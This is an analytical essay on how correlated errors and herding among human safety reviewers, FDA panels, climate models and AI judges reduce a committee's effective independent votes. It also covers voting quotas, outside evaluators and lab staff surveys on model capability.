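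In a second experiment, 100 people answered the same question online. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but never did on difficult ones. The opinion-leader calculation suggests why, if the current majority takes the leader's place. If, as before, people copy 40% of the time and are right 70% of the time when they answer alone, only 42% of new votes are correct while the majority is wrong, so the mistake persists. On an easy question that people answering alone get right 90% of the time, 54% of new votes are correct, and the mistake eventually disappears.

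### Voting in turn on drug committees

The closest real-world evidence comes from the FDA's advisory committees. Until August 2007, their members voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. Since then, they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes afterwards. The FDA made the change because it worried that later voters were following earlier ones.

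Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, studied 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Under sequential voting, 48% of the questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. Panel members may have followed one another when voting sequentially, or the earlier questions, which were decided that way, may have been easier. To separate the two explanations, they built a statistical model in which every member has a private assessment and some also take account of earlier votes. They used the simultaneous votes to learn how members decide when they cannot see one another's choices, and the order of the sequential votes to learn how much members follow earlier voters.

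They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier ones. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes often agree with a member's own view or are too evenly split to change it.

Even this much herding can greatly increase the number of unanimous votes. In simulations where "yes" and "no" were equally likely to be correct, 9% of votes were unanimous under simultaneous voting and 25% under sequential voting. Simultaneous voting also made the committee's overall assessment more accurate, especially when members had poor information or treated each earlier vote as an independent opinion. These accuracy results come from the model, not from the drugs' later records.

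Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55% versus 38%). Newham and Midjord suggest that attending often makes people harder to influence. If so, a lab that brings in an outsider for a single launch and has them speak last may get less independence than it expects.

Members may also follow others because they want to fit in. Saab argues in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* that even FDA experts have a desire to conform that can override their private evidence. A member who votes "safe" to fit in may still believe that the model is unsafe, so asking for a sincere opinion could help. It would not help with Cara in the cascade example, because her vote already reflects what she believes after hearing Ana and Ben.

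### Better discussions

The change in voting procedure also seems to have changed the discussions. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the change, members discussed more topics (measured by the spread of words in the transcripts), directed more of their questions to one another, and shared speaking time more equally. The wider range of topics accounts for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes. The remaining effect, which would include herding, is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

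The proposed explanation is that members have less reason to question their colleagues beforehand if they expect to hear those colleagues' votes before casting their own. If they must all vote at once, discussion is their only chance to learn what the others know, so keeping conclusions hidden until the vote encourages people to share evidence.

Recommendations seem to have improved too. Of the drugs that committees recommended under sequential voting and the FDA approved, 8.6% (6 of 70) later left the market over safety or effectiveness concerns, compared with 3.4% (5 of 145) under simultaneous voting. Among drugs that the FDA approved without a boxed warning, its most serious safety label, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. Committees recommended about the same share of drugs before and after the change, so they had not simply become stricter.

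These comparisons cannot prove that the voting rule caused the improvement. Every committee changed its rule at the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules. Drugs approved later had less time for problems to appear. After adjustment for this difference, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant.

Speaking order in the discussion appears to matter as well as voting order, so simultaneous voting may not remove the influence of earlier speakers. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* reports that on an FDA device panel between 1997 and 2005, members whose seats meant that they spoke later were more likely to vote with the minority, even when everyone voted at once (*p* = 0.045). This does not rule out herding, because the analysis covers only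 meetings with a dissenting minority and so leaves out unanimous votes, in which herding would be most complete.

### Copying through a network

Reviewers who talk informally don't speak in a fixed order, and each may hear from only some of the others. Braha and de Aguiar (July 2026) model this with voters who consult one another repeatedly before a vote. The voters begin with no evidence of their own, and a few committed leaders never change their minds. At each step, one voter picks someone at random and copies that person's current view or, in some versions, takes the opposite one.

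Suppose there are nine voters and five leaders, three of whom favour the correct answer. If the voters listen only to the leaders, each is right 60% of the time and a majority is right 73% of the time. If they also copy one another, each is still right 60% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 1/6 and the majority is right only 66% of the time. The gap widens as the group grows. A very large group is right 69% of the time if its voters also copy one another, and almost always right if they listen only to the leaders.

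Automatic disagreement does not fix correlated errors. If the nine voters take the opposite view one time in ten, the correlation falls, but each voter is then right only 56% of the time because their dissent is not based on evidence.

Braha and de Aguiar also simulated 501 voters with about eight contacts each on average. When a few people had many more contacts than everyone else, errors were more strongly correlated and majorities were less accurate than when contacts were random. The opposite happened when people talked mainly to their neighbours in a ring. Much as in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, well-connected people made the group less accurate by spreading one view widely.

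The model is purely theoretical and leaves out evidence, as Braha and de Aguiar acknowledge. Real reviewers have read a test report and can give reasons, so the model is best treated as a worst case in which people exchange only conclusions.

### Ties among reviewers at a lab

A manager shared by several reviewers could be a hub of this kind. OpenAI's head of safety manages the research leaders for each kind of risk, so an opinion the head gives early could reach every subject team before the Safety Advisory Group meets. There is no public evidence that this happens, and a manager who passed a finding from one team to another would improve the second team's evidence.

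Some personal ties among company leaders are public. For example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and its president, Daniela Amodei, are siblings. This fact alone does not show how such ties affect judgements about a model.

No lab has published data on which reviewers are friends, share a home, or discuss a launch in the same chat channels before giving an opinion. Outsiders also cannot tell whether members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group state their views in turn. If they do, or if they post them one by one in a channel that everyone reads, the first two opinions could start a cascade.

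Friendship does not necessarily make a committee less accurate. In the study of FDA discussions, committees whose members had attended more meetings together covered a wider range of information, possibly because people speak more freely among colleagues they know. But those members were outside experts with no common employer. People who work under the same managers may risk more by disagreeing. Friends who talk every day also have more chances to learn one another's conclusions before anyone has finished reading the evidence.

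A lab's timestamped messages would show who gave an opinion first, how many colleagues agreed before reading the full report, and whether their replies contained new findings or only agreement. They would not show conversations at lunch or at home, so the lab would also have to ask its reviewers whom they had spoken to.

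## Estimating how many independent votes a committee holds

Message logs can show who influenced whom, but not how often reviewers are wrong about the same cases. To measure that, a lab has to record each reviewer's judgements and later compare them with the right answers.

### From records to an estimate

Each reviewer first writes down an answer to the same precisely worded question, before any discussion. When the answer becomes known, someone who took no part in the review marks each judgement right or wrong. The lab then compares the reviewers two at a time. If two reviewers are wrong on shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share *b*, their error correlation is

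ρ = (*b* − *q*₁*q*₂) / √[*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)].

This is the earlier formula for the probability that two reviewers are both wrong, solved for ρ and extended to reviewers of unequal competence. The average ρ over all pairs goes into the formula for the effective number of votes.

Suppose five reviewers have answered ten yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. A cross marks a wrong answer.

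| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gil | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Hana | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Ivo | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Jun | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Number wrong | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

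Each reviewer is wrong on three of the ten questions, so *q* = 0.3 for everyone. Farah and Gil are both wrong on questions 3 and 8, which gives a correlation of ρ = (0.2 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.52. Farah and Hana have the same correlation, as do Gil and Hana. In each of the other seven pairs, both reviewers are wrong on one question, which gives ρ = (0.1 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.05. The average correlation across all ten pairs is 0.19, so the effective number of votes is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.19), or about 2.8.

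Questions 3 and 8 produce most of this result. Without question 8, the average correlation falls to 0.10 and the effective number of votes rises to 3.6. Without either question, the correlation is −0.14 and the formula gives eleven effective votes for a committee of five. An estimate from a real record of ten questions would be just as sensitive to one or two of them.

Safe and unsafe models belong in separate tables. The tilted reviewers from the earlier example recognise 90% of safe models and 45% of unsafe ones, and they vote independently within each group. If one model in five is unsafe, a single table would show an error correlation of about 0.21, because all the reviewers do worse on unsafe models. Separate tables would show the tilt as low competence on unsafe models, which is easier to act on.

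The lab should keep the first answers even if people later change their minds. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially answered something other than "unlikely". After following up with them, Anthropic concluded that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question. METR also warns that people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, though the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure. If the five did misread the threshold, the lab should make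 the question clearer for everyone before the vote.

### Agreement without known answers

How often reviewers agree is not enough to separate shared errors from competence. Two reviewers who agree 90.5% of the time could be independent and each right 95% of the time, or they could each be right 70% of the time with an error correlation of 0.77. A lab may still be tempted to rely on agreement because many launch decisions are never clearly shown to be right or wrong.

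A statistical model can estimate experts' error rates without the correct answers, if the lab accepts its assumptions. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published such a method in 1979, and *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a simplified version to language models. This version treats the correct answer to each question as unknown and gives each expert a fixed reliability. A computer alternates between two steps until the estimates stabilize. It estimates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to experts with higher estimated reliability, and then re-estimates each expert's reliability from how often they chose the probable answers.

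A case with three reviewers shows how agreement can reveal competence. Suppose that models are equally often safe and unsafe, and that each reviewer is equally good at judging both. Write *a* = 2*p* − 1 for how far a reviewer exceeds chance. If the errors are independent, two reviewers agree on a share ½(1 + *a*₁*a*₂) of cases, so doubling their agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives *a*₁*a*₂. If the three pairs agree 62%, 56% and 54% of the time, then

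*a*₁*a*₂ = 0.24, *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.12 and *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.08.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *a*₁² = 0.36, so *a*₁ = 0.6 and the first reviewer's competence is 0.8. The other two reviewers have competences of 0.7 and 0.6.

The calculation needs at least three reviewers who do better or worse than chance, and each reviewer's reliability must be the same on every question. It must also assume that most of them are right more often than wrong, because competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 produce the same agreement rates as competences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Rozza and colleagues prove that their version does not need this assumption, but only for questions with at least three possible answers.

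A lab has most reason to doubt the assumption of conditional independence. Suppose three reviewers each have a competence of 0.7, but the first two always vote together because they follow the same adviser. They agree with each other 100% of the time and with the third reviewer 58% of the time. The calculation then overrates the competence of the first two at 1 and underrates that of the third at 0.58. Scoring people by how often they agree with the majority has the same flaw.

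The calculation also gives wrong results when sharing is less extreme. In the example where the evidence is misleading in a fifth of cases, any two reviewers agree 66% of the time. From that agreement rate, the calculation would estimate their competence at 0.78 instead of 0.70, and would predict that a majority of nine is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. It cannot be used to estimate the error correlation, because it assumes the correlation is zero.

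The method can work well when experts' mistakes differ. Rozza and colleagues chose nine small language models that differed in size, subject and family, and tested them on 1,560 questions. Combined using weights learned from their agreement, the models answered 76.9% correctly, about two points more than the best single model. Weights fitted to known answers did not do significantly better. But in Kohli's study, nine larger models were equivalent to only about two independent votes on the main test. There, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. It beat the majority on another test in the study, 89.5% to 88.7%.

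Rozza and colleagues also tried a version that allows for a "lure", a wrong answer that may attract a whole group of experts at once. The analyst has to specify the group beforehand, but working out which of a lab's reviewers are likely to share a mistake is part of the problem.

### Why twenty decisions are not enough

Known answers avoid these assumptions, but launch decisions supply few of them. Suppose a lab has 20 decisions with clear outcomes, which would already be a good record, and two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.2 in that record. Ronald Fisher's standard approximation converts a correlation *r* into

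*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) after *n* observations. For *r* = 0.2, *z* is 0.203, and with 20 decisions the standard error is 0.243. A 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.27 to 0.68, which converts back to a correlation between −0.27 and 0.59. If all nine members of a committee had a correlation of 0.59, they would be worth 1.6 votes. If it were zero, they would be worth nine.

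The approximation suits measurements that follow a bell curve. Right-or-wrong marks with few errors are less informative. If two reviewers are each wrong in exactly two of 20 decisions, their errors can coincide zero, one or two times, so the estimated correlation can only be −0.11, 0.44 or 1. Even if they err independently, at least one error will coincide 19% of the time. If two independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of being wrong on any decision, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them makes no errors in 20 decisions, which leaves the correlation undefined.

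Averaging over the 36 pairs in a committee of nine improves the estimate, but only so far, because every pair has judged the same 20 cases. In the misleading-evidence example, 20 launches would contain four misleading cases on average, and between one and seven about 96% of the time. Even if reviewers did exactly as well as expected on each kind of case, a record with one misleading case would give an average correlation of 0.07, and the committee would seem to hold 5.8 independent votes. A record with seven would give 0.24 and 3.1 votes. In either case, the lab could still tell that the committee holds fewer than nine.

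The most important failures, in which a rare common cause misleads every reviewer, are harder to find. If this happens in one launch out of fifty, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 decisions on record includes it.

By Fisher's approximation, estimating a pair's correlation of 0.2 to within about 0.1 either way takes roughly 350 decisions. Kohli likewise found that the estimate for nine AI judges settled only after 200 to 300 questions. A lab that made ten launch decisions a year would need 35 years to make 350, and its reviewers would have changed long before then.

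The decisions whose outcomes become known are also an unrepresentative sample. A company rarely learns whether a model it held back was safe, so a record built from known outcomes contains more false approvals than false rejections. The record also leaves out false approvals that caused no visible harm.

### Questions that resolve sooner

A lab can get more data by asking its reviewers other questions. Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts does this with "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cooke scores how well the expert's stated probabilities match the results and how narrow the ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the probabilities match the results too poorly.

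The idea is that a confident expert should earn influence by being right. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside its range. Five or more would fall outside only about once in 600 attempts, so ten questions can expose serious overconfidence. For a launch committee, seed questions might cover unpublished test results for older models, or the share of volunteers who completed a laboratory task with a model's help.

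Cooke's weights measure individual performance, so two experts with the same blind spot can both score well. But the lab can ask hundreds of seed questions and use the experts' answers to fill a table like the one above. The correlations in that table may be more useful than the weights, since Rozza and colleagues report that equal weights often compete well with weights fitted to known answers.

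The lab can get quick feedback by asking every reviewer to predict a current model's score before each test, since the results arrive within days. Numerical forecasts are more informative than yes-or-no answers because the lab can compare how far each reviewer missed and in which direction. A reviewer who underestimates a model may underestimate its score on every test, so ten tests of one model are not ten separate checks. The lab therefore still needs forecasts on many models.

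These forecasts cannot uncover a mistake in the test itself. In the earlier example, a faulty scoring script reported 48 when the right score was 60. A reviewer who predicted 48 would be marked correct, and one who predicted 60 would be marked wrong. A group that made the same error as the script could therefore have an excellent forecasting record.

Planted flaws test directly for shared blind spots. Staff could insert a known mistake into a practice report, such as a scoring error or an unsuitable test set, and record who finds it. Suppose they plant 30 flaws over a year and each of nine reviewers finds 60% of them. If the reviewers were independent, all nine would miss a given flaw with probability 0.4⁹, so the chance of this happening even once in 30 flaws would be less than 1%. A single flaw that everybody missed would therefore be strong evidence of a shared blind spot. This test is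 much quicker than estimating the error correlation ρ, but staff can plant only mistakes they can imagine, and they may have the same blind spots as the reviewers.

People check some judgements in the course of ordinary work. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes early claims by staff that the model had independently made major research contributions. Investigation showed that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or different in kind. Anthropic acknowledges that looking mainly at positive claims introduced some selection bias, so a record of these checks could show who had overrated the model but not who had underrated it.

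### How many climate models are there?

Climate scientists face a similar problem, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. But they can check how well a model reproduces the recent climate. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, did this for 24 models from an international comparison. They compared each model's output with observations from 1979 to 1999 for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and surface temperature. They then mapped each model's errors for each quantity and season, and measured how closely the maps of different models matched.

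Many errors were common to all 24 models. The study therefore removed from each model's error map the part that resembled the average error. Two methods of counting the distinct models that remained gave about 9 and 7.5. Twelve models supplied about 75% of the information in the full set, and a twenty-fifth would have added only 1% to 1.5%. With the common error left in, one of the methods gave only three to four.

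The relevant figure for a launch committee is the one that includes the common error, because a majority cannot correct an error that everyone makes. But that figure isn't directly comparable with the effective number of votes. If every pair of models had the same correlation *r*, the method that gave three to four would reduce to 24/(1 + 23*r*²), while the formula for votes is 24/(1 + 23*r*). At *r* = 0.5, these give 3.6 and 1.9. The first formula measures how varied the error patterns are, and the second measures how precise an average of the models would be. A lab that publishes an effective number should therefore say which formula it used.

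Pennell and Reichler found nine pairs of climate models whose errors were significantly correlated after removing the common part of the errors. In every pair, the models came from the same centre or shared code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, also found strong similarities between models from one institution and between successive versions of one model, but they compared the simulations with one another, not with observations.

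Shared institutions explained little of the overall shortfall, however. When Pennell and Reichler dropped one model from each of six same-centre pairs, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Models from different centres had similar designs and errors, much as programmers at two universities made the same mistakes in the software experiment.

The climate precedent is also limited, because some research suggests that a model's skill at simulating the average climate is a weak predictor of how well it simulates trends. Similarly, reviewers who err together on seed questions may show a different pattern of errors on a real launch, when the stakes and the evidence are different.

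### Anthropic's staff surveys

Climate scientists could compare errors at thousands of points on the globe. Anthropic's surveys include only one question about each model, so nobody can estimate from them how correlated the respondents' errors are. The formula can still show how much the number of independent votes depends on that correlation.

Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6 and later 18 about Claude Mythos Preview. In the later survey, one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level with three more months of work on its tools. The table uses the 17–1 split on whether the model had already reached that level. The correlations are assumed, and the odds also assume that each person has a competence of 0.7 on this question and that the two answers were equally likely beforehand.

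| Assumed ρ | Effective votes, 16 staff | Effective votes, 18 staff | Rough odds that the 17 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 18 | 770,000 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 1,500 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 150 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6 to 1 |

The odds come from a rule of thumb that scales the logarithm of the independent odds in proportion to the effective number of votes. These figures may be somewhat too high, since the rule gives about 20 to 1 for the nine unanimous reviewers with misleading evidence, where the exact answer was 13 to 1. Even so, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the apparent odds by more than 99.9%. The two extra respondents in the later survey add almost nothing once ρ reaches 0.2.

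The choice of which answers to count matters about as much as the correlation. At ρ = 0.2, the first answers to the Opus 4.6 survey, 11 against 5, would give odds of less than 4 to 1. The 15 answers left after the follow-up, all on one side, would give about 28 to 1. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations for Mythos Preview, although it suspected that they would have lowered the number of people who rated the model highly. The Mythos Preview survey is therefore the better record of what people thought on their own.

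The answer options also limit what anyone can learn from the earlier survey. The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would give the same reply. METR recommended surveying more people, letting them state any percentage, and using neutral wording instead of asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use rather than the survey.

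Marking the old answers would also be difficult because Anthropic employs the people it would be marking. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company judges that this newer model is still far from substituting for its researchers. On that basis, the 17 were right about Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic's staff share a mistaken idea of what a researcher's job requires, the company's judgement may contain the same mistake. External tests produced findings consistent with Anthropic's, which makes this less likely. In future surveys, a lab could avoid the problem by naming a specific task, a deadline and an outside judge in advance.

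## Who should vote, and how many must agree

If a lab suspects that its nine reviewers provide only as much information as three or four independent ones, it can change who votes so that fewer mistakes are common to all of them. It can also require more approvals before a release, but this helps much less when one mistake can mislead the whole committee.

### Splitting the evidence

In the 80/20 example, nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time share one set of evidence, and their majority is right 80% of the time. Suppose the lab instead has three teams produce separate sets of tests and gives each set to three reviewers. Each set is misleading in a fifth of cases, independently of the others, and each reviewer is still right 70% of the time. A group of three casts zero, one, two or three correct votes with probabilities 0.075, 0.165, 0.345 and 0.415. Across the three groups, a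 majority of the nine reviewers is right 86% of the time.

| Separate sets of evidence | Reviewers per set | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.804 |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 0.835 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.862 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.901 |

Using three separate sets of evidence closes about 60% of the gap between fully shared and fully independent evidence, but it costs more. If the lab has to split a fixed testing budget, each set will probably be worse than the single one it replaces. Splitting stops helping once each smaller set is misleading in more than about 27% of cases, compared with 20% for the single set. Three teams that use the same software to draw out a model's abilities have not really produced three separate sets.

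Reviewers can share results across groups once they have recorded their first judgements. Suppose everyone then sees all three sets of results, can tell which answer at least two of them support, and reads this combined evidence as reliably as a single set. At least two of the three sets are sound in 89.6% of cases, and under these assumptions the majority of reviewers is right 89% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from having three sources, so there is little reason to keep the results apart after the first judgements.

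### One outsider or several more insiders

Suppose the lab keeps one set of evidence but replaces one of the nine reviewers with an outsider who has separate evidence and is also right 70% of the time. Majority accuracy rises from 0.804 to 0.811. Adding insiders instead would raise it to at most 0.807, with thirteen reviewers. Replacing three insiders with three such outsiders, each with separate evidence, raises accuracy to 0.836.

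The single outsider decides the result only when the other eight split four to four. A ninth insider would be right in 59% of those cases, because an even split suggests that the evidence is misleading. An outsider who is less competent than the insiders can therefore still help if their competence is above about 0.59. An outsider at 0.55 would make the committee slightly less accurate.

Outsiders matter more when the insiders are unanimous. If nine insiders agree after reading the same evidence, the odds that they are right are about 13 to 1. Each extra insider who agrees multiplies those odds by only 8/7, because insiders are almost as likely to agree when the evidence misleads them all. Agreement from an outsider with a competence of 0.7 multiplies the odds by 7/3, more than six extra insiders would. If the outsider disagrees, the odds fall to less than 6 to 1. A chair who just adds the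 outsider's vote to the count loses most of this information.

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that if AI models' errors are independent and their answers are combined in the best possible way, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. They also prove that if the errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions from the rest of the panel can add more than a stronger one that fails on the same questions. In their example, a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72% answered a medical question correctly and a panel averaging 81% got it wrong. This is only one question, but their method of choosing panels, which accounts for overlap between models, also beat choosing the most accurate models on three sets of test questions. The method needs questions with known answers, and a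 lab has few of those for its human reviewers.

### One vote per institution

A simpler remedy would be to give each institution one vote, however many people it sends. This avoids the difficulty of estimating error correlations. Climate scientists call this approach "institutional democracy", and in 2016 Martin Leduc and colleagues examined whether it is a good proxy for the independence of climate models.

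Suppose the lab's nine reviewers cast one vote, decided by majority, which is right 80.4% of the time, and two outside institutions send one expert each, with separate evidence. If each outsider is right 70% of the time, the majority of the three institutional votes is right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.1% if all eleven people vote individually. If each outsider is right only 60% of the time, one vote per institution lowers accuracy to 74.6%, while one vote per person gives 81.0%. By the earlier rule for newcomers, one vote per institution improves on the lab's own majority only if each outsider is right more than about 67% of the time.

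Giving each institution one vote is risky because the other institutions may have poorer judgment. It also relies on people in different institutions making different mistakes. Evidence from climate models gives this assumption only modest support. Pennell and Reichler found that models built at different centres shared many errors, and reviewers from rival labs might too.

### Requiring more approvals

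Suppose reviewers approve safe models 90% of the time and unsafe ones 55% of the time, as the tilted reviewers did earlier. If they vote independently, a majority of nine approves 62% of unsafe models. The table shows the effect of requiring more approvals in two situations. In the first, the reviewers vote independently on every model. In the second, half of unsafe models look safe to nearly everyone, and each reviewer approves them 90% of the time. The other half look safe to few people, and each reviewer approves them 20% of the time. The average approval rate for unsafe models is 55% in both situations.

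| Approvals required | Safe models rejected | Unsafe models approved, independent votes | Unsafe models approved, half misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.1% | 62% | 51% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.8% | 36% | 50% |
| 7 of 9 | 5% | 15% | 47% |
| 8 of 9 | 23% | 4% | 39% |
| 9 of 9 | 61% | 0.5% | 19% |

If votes are independent, requiring eight approvals cuts false approvals from 62% to 4% but also rejects 23% of safe models. If half of the unsafe models are misleading and look safe to everyone, the same rule still rejects 23% of safe models and approves 39% of unsafe ones. This is because it approves 77% of the misleading models, the same rate as for safe models.

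At five approvals, the misleading models make the committee better, because it catches almost all of the other half. At six or more, they make it worse. Kaniovski's work on juries explains the switch. He showed that there is a quota at which the correlation between votes makes no difference to the result. If there are no correlations beyond pairs, and each reviewer approves with probability *a*, that quota is

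1 + (*n* − 1)*a* approvals.

For nine reviewers and *a* = 0.55, it is 5.4. Positive correlation makes approval less likely under rules that require fewer approvals than this number and more likely under rules that require more. The second situation in the table follows the same pattern, although it involves more than pairwise correlation.

Kaniovski found that a jury can be less accurate under the correlation-robust quota than under simple majority. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of simple majority when there are only pairwise correlations. For nine reviewers with *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.19, the formula gives about 0.71, well below the 0.80 in the 80/20 example. With *p* = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2, it gives 0.57, so the lab would do better to ask just one of them. The paper also models reviewers who learn over time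 but grow more alike as they do. In its baseline case, only committees of seven or more can become more accurate than one person learning alone. That result is purely theoretical, but it suggests a drawback to letting a small committee serve together for years.

### What each mistake costs

The best voting rule depends on how bad the lab considers each kind of error. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and the lab considers a false approval 20 times as bad as a false rejection. A vote count then justifies release only if it is at least five times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (20 × 0.2/0.8 = 5). If votes are independent, eight approvals are 11 times as likely for a safe model and seven are only 1.6 times as likely, so the lab should require eight.

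In the second situation, a safe model is only twice as likely as an unsafe one to get all nine approvals. One in nine unanimously approved models would still be unsafe, so the lab should not release a model on the strength of the votes under any quota and needs better evidence. Correlation can also lower the best quota. If a false approval were only four times as bad as a false rejection, the best rule would be to require seven approvals with independent votes and six with misleading models.

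A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of safety than a vote with one dissent. If reviewers in the example instead approved the misleading half of unsafe models 95% of the time and the other half 15%, a 9–0 vote would be only 1.2 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, while an 8–1 vote would be 2.6 times as likely. This happens because the misleading models get unanimous approval more often than safe models do.

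Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, point out this possibility and test how much such calculations help in practice. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tests with known answers, judging whether evidence supports a claim, whether a maths solution is correct, whether a program works and whether an answer is true. From the odd-numbered items, they estimated how often each model erred and how strongly each pair's errors were correlated. They used these estimates to choose how many approvals to require in committees of three to nine models, under several assumptions about how bad a wrong approval is relative to a wrong rejection. Then they measured the losses on the even-numbered items.

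| Rule | Average loss (scaled) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best quota, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Best quota, allowing for correlated errors | 50.77 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for how much worse one type of error is than the other, and a fifth from accounting for correlations. That is encouraging for a lab that can't estimate how correlated its reviewers' errors are, because it can still decide which errors are worse and by how much. But accounting for correlation changed the chosen quota in 41% of cases, and the benchmarks may not include anything like an unsafe model that nearly every reviewer would approve.

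Li and Hai also calculate how often a very large committee would be wrong. They assume that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all members share. Between models from different families, the correlation of these scores was about 0.6. (Hidden scores are usually more strongly correlated than right-or-wrong marks.) By their formula, an unlimited committee whose members are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with 20% for one member. All of these results are for language models, and nobody has repeated the work with human safety reviewers.

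A lab with a strict rule can reject fewer safe models by treating a failed vote as a request for more testing. Suppose a model that gets fewer than eight approvals goes to a second review, with new tests and nine fresh judgements, under the same rule. With independent votes, the lab ends up rejecting 5% of safe models and approving about 8% of unsafe ones. Requiring seven approvals in a single review rejects the same share of safe models but approves 15% of unsafe ones. The second review takes time, and nearly every unsafe model goes through it. If it reuses the old evidence, that evidence can mislead the judges again, and the second review raises the share of unsafe models approved from 39% to 47%.

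### Writing judgements down before the discussion

A strict quota protects a lab only if the approvals come from separate judgements. In the earlier example of an information cascade, where most of the nine reviewers follow the first two to speak, at least eight approve an unsafe model in about 13% of cases, compared with about 0.04% if they voted independently. A chair who asks for opinions around the table and then applies an eight-of-nine rule therefore loses nearly all of the rule's protection.

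Before the committee discusses the evidence, each reviewer can write down a judgement and the main reason for it, and the chair can reveal them all at once. The committee then votes again after the discussion. The lab should keep both counts, because the first shows how many people reached the conclusion separately, and the second reflects anything that one reviewer found and the others missed. If the first count is 5–4 and the second 9–0, the chair should ask what new evidence changed four minds.

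This measure takes the least effort of any in this section. It requires an extra round of voting and time to word the question precisely. Reviewers may become attached to their written answers, which would make the discussion less useful.

### Outside evaluators move in

All of these measures work better if some of the judgements come from outside the company, and since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators working inside a lab should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety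 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The companies then had to negotiate terms. Two unnamed people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ a good deal:

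| Evaluator and lab | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with six staff on site | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
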